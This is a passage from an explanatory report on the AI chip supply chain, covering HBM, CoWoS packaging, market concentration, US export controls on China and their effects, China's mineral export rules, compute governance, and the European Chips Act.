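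Accelerators can also work without HBM. Cerebras, an American company, designs a chip that takes up most of a wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory directly on it, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025). This memory is very fast, but a Rubin accelerator has more than six times as much in its HBM. TSMC makes the Cerebras chip at 5 nm, so Cerebras's customers do not depend on Korean memory but still depend on Taiwan.

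### Why CoWoS puts the memory beside the processor

Eight HBM4 stacks have more than 16,000 data wires in total. Wires on a normal circuit board are tens of microns wide, so that many cannot fit around the edge of a processor. Longer wires also use more energy per bit, and their signals get weaker and blurrier.

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, roughly the order of the steps. TSMC first makes a silicon interposer, a thin piece of silicon with wiring but usually no transistors. It prints the wiring with the same kind of equipment it uses for chips, so the wires can be about a micron wide or less. It then places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer and connects them through thousands of microbumps, so data travels only a few millimeters between them. Other connections run down through the interposer to the substrate, a small, dense circuit board that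 connects the package to the rest of the server.

TSMC developed its CoWoS packaging for chips other than AI accelerators and had it in production by 2012. AMD sold the first graphics card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2015, using other companies for the packaging. A year later, Nvidia combined HBM with CoWoS in its P100 accelerator. A foundry that also packages the chips it makes has an advantage, because one company is responsible for finding out why a finished package doesn't work. Epoch AI notes that a failed packaging attempt can ruin the processor and all the memory attached to it.

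*Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that an interposer is expensive because it has to be large enough to hold all the chips. Intel's alternative, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges inside the substrate, only where two chips need to exchange data. TSMC now has a version of CoWoS that also uses small bridges, and Nvidia adopted it for Blackwell. EMIB is probably the most developed alternative to CoWoS, but an accelerator company that switches to it has to redesign the package and test how it copes with heat and bending.

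Nvidia is also paying other packaging companies to expand. Its press release *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) describes agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, an American company, for plants in Arizona and South Korea. SPIL, a Taiwanese company, will add lines that can make interposers and assemble and test packages, and expects the extra capacity by mid-2029. Because SPIL is building in Taiwan, its expansion will reduce Nvidia's dependence on TSMC but not on Taiwan.

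### Substrates, testing and racks

The substrate consists of layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film. Nearly all of this film comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, is the main supplier of the special glass cloth that keeps the substrate from warping when it heats up. Other companies make similar materials, but substrate makers have to test any replacement for a long time, because a substrate that bends even slightly can break the connections above it.

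The substrates come from more places than the film does. Nvidia buys them from Ibiden in Japan, Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. But more substrate suppliers would not help much if the film ran out. New substrate capacity also takes a long time to add. Kinsus plans to expand its production for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, but the added production will start only in the second half of 2027, and the full increase is due in the third quarter of 2028.

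Companies such as King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) in Taiwan test the chips. Testing is easier to move than packaging because it mainly requires test machines and people who know the product. KYEC is expanding into the United States. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, and that TSMC finishes the processor wafer about two weeks before that. The HBM must be available when packaging starts.

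Finally, server makers put the accelerators on boards and the boards into racks. Carpinelli and colleagues list the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Inventec among the large contract manufacturers. Their factories are more widely spread than TSMC's, with some in Mexico and the United States, and American companies such as Dell and Supermicro also build servers. This is the easiest step to move to another company or country, though some of the parts are hard to replace. For example, Nvidia's racks use a cable assembly with 1,500 small cables, and its supplier, Amphenol, built more than a hundred automated production lines to make it, including some at a factory in Vietnam.

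Taiwanese companies also assemble servers with Google's and Amazon's accelerators, as Lee (2026) reports in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*. A cloud company that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own can save money and gain bargaining power, but it still depends on most of the same factories.

### Korean memory goes to Taiwan

South Korea now sends a larger share of its chip exports to Taiwan. Taiwan received 6.6 percent of South Korea's memory-chip exports in 2022 and 28.6 percent in 2025, according to a Bank of Korea study reported in *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도* (박, 2026). Taiwan's share of all Korean chip exports rose from 9.0 to 19.9 percent, while China's fell from 53.1 to 40.3 percent. South Korea exported $185 billion of chips in 2025, so about $37 billion of them went to Taiwan.

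The main reason is that HBM has to go to TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan to be joined to the processor. *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026) gives the same explanation. However, the 28.6 percent also includes ordinary DRAM and flash memory, which Taiwanese server makers buy. The figures are also in dollars, so Taiwan's share rises when the memory it buys rises in price relative to the memory China buys.

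Most of the final customers are American. In a second report, published in November 2026, the Bank of Korea found that much of the HBM shipped to Taiwan ends up in the United States. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) gives the example of SK Hynix. Over the past year, half of the memory exports from its two main Korean sites went to Taiwan and 41 percent to China and Hong Kong, but the United States accounted for 69 percent of the company's revenue in 2025. Export statistics record where a shipment goes next, while the company's accounts more closely reflect who pays for it.

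South Korea has become very dependent on this trade. Four memory-related products, including HBM and DRAM, accounted for about 77 percent of the growth in the country's total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Production is also concentrated within the country, with Seoul and the surrounding region making 82.3 percent of its chips in 2025.

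Some of the HBM bypasses Taiwan. 권 reports that 22 percent of Korean HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, and that analysts at the investment bank Bernstein attributed much of this to SK Hynix. Intel has large packaging plants in Malaysia, so some of that memory may be for accelerators that don't use CoWoS. One month of exports is too little to show a lasting change.

### Concentration at each step

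Akimitsu compiled the following figures in August 2026. An HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge (EUV) lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | top three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | top three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
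| AI accelerators | largest company, 86% | not calculated |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not calculated |

The cloud market looks fairly competitive, but its companies compete for chips from a supply chain whose earlier stages are much more concentrated. A company with 86 percent of accelerator sales would by itself give that market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,400.

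The lithography score is solid. (Export controls on EUV machines also determine which countries can use them.) Some of the other scores are weaker, including the one for packaging, which relies on a single TrendForce estimate of TSMC's share. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The packaging score also depends on how the market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own name for its technology, and a wider definition that included all advanced packaging would give a lower score. But even if TSMC's share were only 70 percent, the index would be at least 4,900.

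HBM market shares change too quickly for one figure to stay reliable for long. Counterpoint's estimates give a concentration index of about 4,800 for the second quarter of 2025 and about 3,900 a year later, because Samsung's share rose sharply relative to SK Hynix's. For the third quarter of 2026, Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this indirectly, from the exports of the Korean provinces where the two companies have their plants. Epoch AI also uses Counterpoint's shares and warns that they may be inaccurate.

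Samsung's gains spread HBM revenue more evenly among companies but increased the share going to South Korean companies. SK Hynix and Samsung together had 79 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and about 82 percent a year later. Switching from SK Hynix to Samsung therefore does not protect a buyer against a crisis in South Korea.

The 92 percent figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication is the most dated, because it comes from a 2021 report. Varas and colleagues put Taiwan's share of capacity at 10 nm and below at only 47 percent in their 2020 study. The difference probably comes mostly from whether Intel's 10 nm fabs are counted, and neither figure describes production in 2026. The cloud score uses revenue from all cloud services as a stand-in for computing capacity. Carpinelli and colleagues think that most of this revenue still comes from conventional services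 such as web hosting and databases, so the score is a poor measure of who owns the world's AI accelerators.

### Losing an input or paying more for it

Akimitsu argues that the danger of a chokepoint is mainly that buyers lose the input, not that they have to pay more for it. The argument starts from a standard result in economics:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

C is the cost of making a product, p is the price of one input, and θ is that input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of the cost and its price doubles, the product costs about 0.1 percent more. But if the input is unavailable and has no substitute, the company can't make the product. Gallium is Akimitsu's main example, because a chip contains so little of it.

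The same argument applies to several steps in the accelerator's production. By the rough calculation above, if TSMC doubled its price for 3 nm wafers, a Rubin accelerator would cost about $1,250 more to make, which Nvidia could easily absorb. But if TSMC stopped delivering wafers, Nvidia would have nothing to sell within a few months. The film in the substrate is an even clearer example.

Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals and doesn't test it on memory. It works less well for HBM, which Epoch AI describes as one of the most expensive inputs of an advanced accelerator. If HBM made up 40 percent of the production cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by 40 percent. Buyers are also vulnerable to HBM shortages, since an accelerator designed for eight stacks is useless without them.

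The distinction matters less in a severe shortage, because prices rise until some buyers give up. Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi said in November 2026 that memory customers had moved from negotiating prices to competing for supply, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). That fits Akimitsu's view that buyers most fear losing access, even to an expensive input.

### Many chips, but few for AI

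A country can make a large share of the world's chips and still be unable to make an accelerator, because the most advanced chips use a small share of the world's wafers. Epoch AI estimates that all foundries produced about 1.1 million wafers in the 3 nm and 5 nm families in the last quarter of 2025, or about 360,000 a month. That equals roughly 810,000 of the smaller 200 mm wafers in which the industry usually counts capacity. Knometa put world capacity at 21.6 million of these a month at the end of 2021, and it has grown since. All 3 nm and 5 nm chips, including those for phones and computers, therefore used less than 4 percent of the world's wafer capacity.

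China has about a quarter of the world's chipmaking capacity, but its older fabs, which make chips for cars, appliances and power supplies, can't be switched to 3 nm production. They lack EUV machines and engineers with experience of the process, and much of each building might also have to change.

The same is true of memory. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. But Counterpoint's estimates for the previous quarter showed no measurable share of HBM revenue for any company other than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. To sell HBM, a company that makes good DRAM still has to learn to drill, thin and stack the chips, and then get an accelerator company to approve the finished memory.

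Conversely, a country with a small share of chip production can control something needed to make every accelerator. The Netherlands has few fabs and none at the leading edge, but no one can make a Rubin processor without ASML's machines.

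## 2019 to 2026: export controls and China's own supply chain

The Dutch government can keep a country from building leading-edge fabs by refusing ASML an export license. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Akimitsu draws on, described this kind of power as a chokepoint effect. A state with legal authority over an irreplaceable supplier can cut its rivals off from everything that depends on that supplier.

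Export controls work best when the buyer has no other source and can't get the product secondhand. An EUV machine meets both conditions because it is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep running. An accelerator is also hard to replace, but it is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase.

The United States has extended its export controls to goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under American export law if the fab used American equipment or the designer used American software. Nearly every advanced fab uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California. American officials can therefore forbid TSMC from selling a chip to a Chinese company, and TSMC would risk losing access to machines and repairs if it sold the chip anyway.

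### EUV machines and Huawei, 2019 to 2020

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. After lobbying by American officials, the Dutch government let ASML's export license lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to mainland China.

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a license to supply it. TSMC could still make Huawei's phone processors and its Ascend accelerators, because those were not American exports. The department closed this gap in May 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries that September, although Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

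Huawei turned to SMIC, which the department added to the list in December 2020. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made by multiple patterning on older ASML machines. Huawei also kept getting chips from TSMC through other companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.4 million accelerators.

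### The limits on accelerators and equipment, 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of AI accelerators to all of China. The Commerce Department's measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

The 2022 rule scored chips by multiplying their trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. It restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to other chips and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

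| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

In October 2023, the department dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought the A800 under the rule. It also limited performance per square millimeter to stop companies from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance but faster memory. The memory made it good at running models, but it was much less useful for training them.

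The 2022 rule also restricted the supply of equipment to Chinese fabs that made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Americans needed a license even to service machines there. Chinese fabs could still have bought from Japanese and Dutch companies, so the United States persuaded both governments to add their own restrictions in 2023.

Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they could still get, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024. These machines were older types than EUV, but SMIC had already made 7 nm chips with such equipment.

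### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted exports of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. Companies had until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth around $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December.

The Ascend 910C's 128 gigabytes of memory require eight stacks of the older type that made up most of Huawei's stockpile. If all 7 million stacks were of that type, they could have supplied about 875,000 accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025. Samsung had other Chinese customers and some stacks may have had a different capacity, but a month of shipments could have supplied most of a year's production, so buyers have a strong reason to stockpile when a control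 is announced before it takes effect.

### Nvidia's sales to China, 2025 and 2026

American policy on finished accelerators changed several times in less than two years. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April, then reversed that decision three months later. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero.

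President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance. Under a January 2026 rule, officials reviewed license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

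The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The figures come from a congressional committee and appear in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 percent of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

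Few of these chips seem to have reached mainland China, because Beijing also requires permission to import them. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

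On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation there in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it would mean a price of only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

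### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use an accelerator without importing it by renting one in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia, and sending its data over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule against such remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026.

Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. By the scores in the table, that is about 760 H100s or 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would fill roughly three server racks. The limit also applies to several data centers that operate as one, so a company can't avoid it just by spreading its chips over more sites. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license.

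The rule also requires licenses for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so details such as the 12 million limit may change.

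### How many accelerators China can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The difference in computing power is much larger because Nvidia's chips are faster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei would reach only 6 percent. The real gap is probably larger still, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

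Chinese companies other than Huawei also make accelerators. Cambricon, for example, aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs HBM, so the two companies may not both be able to carry out their plans.

Memory limits Huawei more than processors do. This is Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for its 2026 accelerators comes from:

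| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory without HBM's speed | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the accelerators use no HBM. About two-thirds of the rest use foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the reply.

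Chinese production of HBM should grow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as China supplies in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 implies that Huawei's chips would provide about 1 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. If it could also smuggle in ten times as much HBM as China produced for it, its share would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's total.

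SMIC's capacity for processors looks ample by comparison. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. The Ascend 950 accelerators in the table need about 2.1 million dies. Roughly 140 of these dies fit on a wafer, so even if only 30 percent of them worked, Huawei would need little more than 4,000 wafers a month. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' accelerators, but those are unlikely to use all the remaining capacity.

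### Advanced chips without EUV

Huawei reduced the die size from 665 square millimeters in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield model used earlier for accelerators predicts that 30 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 14 percent of the larger ones. JP Morgan estimates, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend, while TSMC takes around three for similar nodes. The longer cycle slows production and also slows SMIC in learning how to improve its process.

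SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by about 20 percent. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade, because every further step without EUV needs more exposures.

Chinese engineers are working on several ways around this. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reports that one group of researchers has outlined a way to make chips below 3 nm with older lithography machines, though much work remains between an outline and a process with a good yield. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, but the first Ascend built this way is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips at a much denser node. China is also developing its own EUV machines.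 Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be ready for production before 2030.

### China's controls on minerals

China also controls some chokepoints in the chip supply chain. In August 2023, it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, metals used in power, radio and optical chips. An accelerator's processor is made of silicon, but a data center also needs power supplies and optical links, which can contain chips made with these metals. In December 2024, one day after the American rule on HBM, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

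In April 2025, China added export license requirements for seven rare earths, including yttrium, which is used in the coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. In October 2025, it announced a rule much like the American one on foreign products. Companies anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese license to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for use in chips at 14 nm and below.

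Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that month. China then suspended the October rule for a year and suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. The United States suspended a recent rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China's threat therefore seems to have won a concession on export controls within weeks. Trump approved the H200 in December, but he had other reasons for doing so, including months of lobbying by Huang.

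China's position may be easier to challenge than ASML's. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are the least concentrated stage of supply and refining is the most concentrated. Gallium has no deposits of its own and is a by-product of aluminum ore, which many countries process. Those countries could recover gallium too if a government or customer would pay more than the Chinese price. But building a refinery takes years, so a sudden ban could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

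### Do the controls work?

American export controls have made accelerators scarcer in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Beijing has caused some of this scarcity by keeping out H200s that the United States had approved. The high prices of Blackwell servers are better evidence of the American controls' effect, because those controls ban the sale of Blackwell servers to China.

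Chinese AI models nevertheless remain close to the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, 2026, the leading model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Three months is much less than the gap in chip production would suggest. If capability depended only on computing power, the lag would be

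$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{ratio of computing power})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

If the computing power used to train the best models grows fivefold each year, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power would be two years behind. That is about the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. A developer three months behind would have about two-thirds of the leader's computing power.

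Much of the difference arises because Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone. They also have accelerators they bought before each new rule, smuggled in, or rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with large uncertainty. That is roughly an eighth of what Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone, but three times Huawei's output for the year.

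A single training run also needs only part of a country's chips. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would occupy about 320,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. China's estimated total could support almost nine such runs at once. But many companies share those chips and also use them to serve customers, so the shortage probably limits the number of experiments they can run and users they can serve more than the size of a single training run. A reporter who visited several leading Chinese AI companies concluded in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that compute shortages were holding them back.

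Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of a stronger American one. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Published research also saves computing power, because a company may need only a few experiments to copy a method that another found after many failures. Distillation and published research both help more with catching up than with taking the lead.

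Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released. Benchmarks can also make models look closer in ability than they are, particularly when developers have trained them for similar tests.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, because Chinese models might have been level or ahead without them. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. In April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee credited the controls with strengthening the American lead (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Both claims are hard to test. The controls' effect may also grow after 2026,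 once Huawei has used up its foreign parts and if the new rule makes it harder to rent chips abroad.

### Can governments control AI through chips?

Export controls are one example of compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI more easily through chips than through data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large data centers can be detected because they need thousands of accelerators and a lot of power. A seller can refuse to supply chips to someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The number and performance of chips are easy to measure. And a few companies control the steps needed to make chips, so a government needs only their cooperation.

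Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. Governments could find out who is training very large models, for example through reports from cloud companies, direct computing power toward useful research, and enforce rules by denying chips to those who break them. The paper warns that such powers could harm privacy and put too much control in a few hands, and that more efficient algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips. It therefore recommends focusing on very large amounts of computing power.

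The Chinese case supports some of these reasons better than others. Concentration has given the United States a great deal of power over EUV machines and HBM. Excluding China has worked less well for finished chips and dies, because intermediaries can resell them. Violations have also been harder to detect than those reasons imply, since TSMC unknowingly made millions of dies for Huawei. Distillation is a further problem because it lets a developer benefit from computing power that it neither owns nor rents.

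The main objection to using this power is that it gives rivals a reason to build their own supply chain. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese-made chips seem to have rolled out faster as American controls tightened, and that more developers are adapting their models to Chinese hardware. Huang made a similar argument in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales that Nvidia loses to Huawei fund Huawei's research, and Chinese programmers who get used to Huawei's software have less reason to return to Nvidia's.

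Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but the controls did give Chinese companies a reason to improve domestic chipmaking. Before 2020, Huawei had little reason to help SMIC improve, because it could buy better chips from TSMC. A state that cuts off supply also can't easily restore the buyer's dependence by allowing sales again. When the United States approved H200 exports to China, Beijing held back most of the imports and told companies to prefer Chinese chips for running models, according to The Information.

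China now limits its dependence on the United States whether or not Washington allows sales, which weakens the case for selling more. It was also subsidizing its chip industry heavily before 2019. The strength of the objection that controls push China to build its own supply chain depends mainly on how long each chokepoint takes to replace. Huawei replaced TSMC's processors with weaker ones from SMIC within a few years, and Chinese HBM is on its way. After seven years of controls, China has not yet replaced EUV machines. If Epoch AI's 2030 estimate is right, the controls will have delayed China's EUV capability by more than a decade and given it a much stronger reason to finish its own machine.

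## 2021 to 2026: Europe's 20 percent target and Japan's return

China is building its own supply chain because it lost access to foreign suppliers. The European Union and Japan kept their access, but the chip shortage that began in 2020 persuaded both that they depended too much on foreign factories. Both have since paid TSMC and other companies to build fabs at home, and Japan has moved faster.

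### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

When the pandemic closed showrooms in the spring of 2020, carmakers canceled many of their chip orders. Foundries gave the freed capacity to makers of laptops, game consoles and network equipment, products that sold well because people were stuck at home. When car sales recovered within months, sooner than carmakers had expected, the carmakers had to queue behind these customers. A wafer spends roughly three months in a fab, and its chips then need several weeks of packaging and testing, so new orders were slow to fill even when foundries had capacity.

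Cars mostly use chips made at old nodes, and fabs had little spare capacity for these because their low prices had discouraged companies from adding more. In early 2021, a winter storm stopped several fabs in Texas, and a fire damaged a Japanese fab belonging to Renesas, one of the largest suppliers of car chips. Buyers also lengthened the queues by ordering more than they needed in the hope of getting enough. Demand for phones and computers fell in 2022, which ended the shortage for most buyers, but some carmakers were still waiting for parts in 2023.

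A car can contain more than a thousand chips, and lacking just one that costs a dollar can keep it from leaving the factory. German plants built about 3.1 million cars in 2021, down from 4.7 million in 2019. Output fell to its 1975 level, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), an audit of European chip policy since 2013.

The shortage won political support for a European chip policy whose main target concerned cutting-edge chips, but the auditors point out that these were not the main problem. In a Commission survey of 43 companies in July 2022, most of the demand the companies expected through 2024 was for chips at 65 to 90 nm.

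### What the 20 percent measures

The European Commission set its 20 percent target in March 2021, before it had proposed any chip law. It wanted the EU to make 20 percent of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, measured by value, by 2030. The Commission defined cutting-edge as below 5 nm, and sustainable as ten times more energy-efficient than in 2021. It put the EU's share in 2020 at 10 percent.

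The auditors found that the Commission had calculated the 10 percent from the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, across the whole value chain. A footnote in the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposal for a second law, shows that this includes design software, equipment and materials as well as chips. Europe's share of cutting-edge production was zero in 2020, when only TSMC and Samsung were making 5 nm chips. The auditors also say that the EU could make nothing below 22 nm, but this overlooks Intel's 14 nm fab in Ireland.

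By this measure, Europe's share rises when ASML sells an EUV machine to TSMC, but it would hardly rise if TSMC opened a fab in Germany, because TSMC is headquartered in Taiwan. Attracting foreign chipmakers therefore does little to raise the figure the Commission uses to judge that policy.

The auditors estimate that reaching 20 percent would require about four times the production capacity. That is what one would expect if the world market doubled over the decade:

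$$\frac{\text{EU output in 2030}}{\text{EU output in 2020}} = \frac{20\%}{10\%} \times 2 = 4$$

The market has since grown much faster in dollar terms. World chip sales were about $440 billion in 2020. WSTS forecast $1.51 trillion for 2026 and raised this to $1.8 trillion on December 1. At that level, doubling Europe's share would mean about eight times its 2020 revenue. Much of the growth comes from more expensive memory, which Europe hardly makes, so its share of sales can fall even when all its fabs are running at full capacity.

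### Who pays under the Chips Act

The first European Chips Act came into force in September 2023. It has three parts, which Lotito (2026) reviews for the European Parliament in *The European Chips Act*. The first part funds research, including pilot lines where companies can try out new processes. The second covers subsidies for factories. Under the third, governments monitor supply, and in a crisis the Commission can require subsidized plants to fill urgent orders first.

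The Commission announced the Act as a package of at least €43 billion, which it expected private investors to match. The auditors worked out where the roughly €86 billion would come from:

| Source of the money | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| Private companies | about 43 |
| National governments | 35.3 |
| EU funds under the Commission's direct management | 4.5 |
| Additional equity from investors alongside EU funds | 2.1 |
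| Other EU funds | 1.4 |

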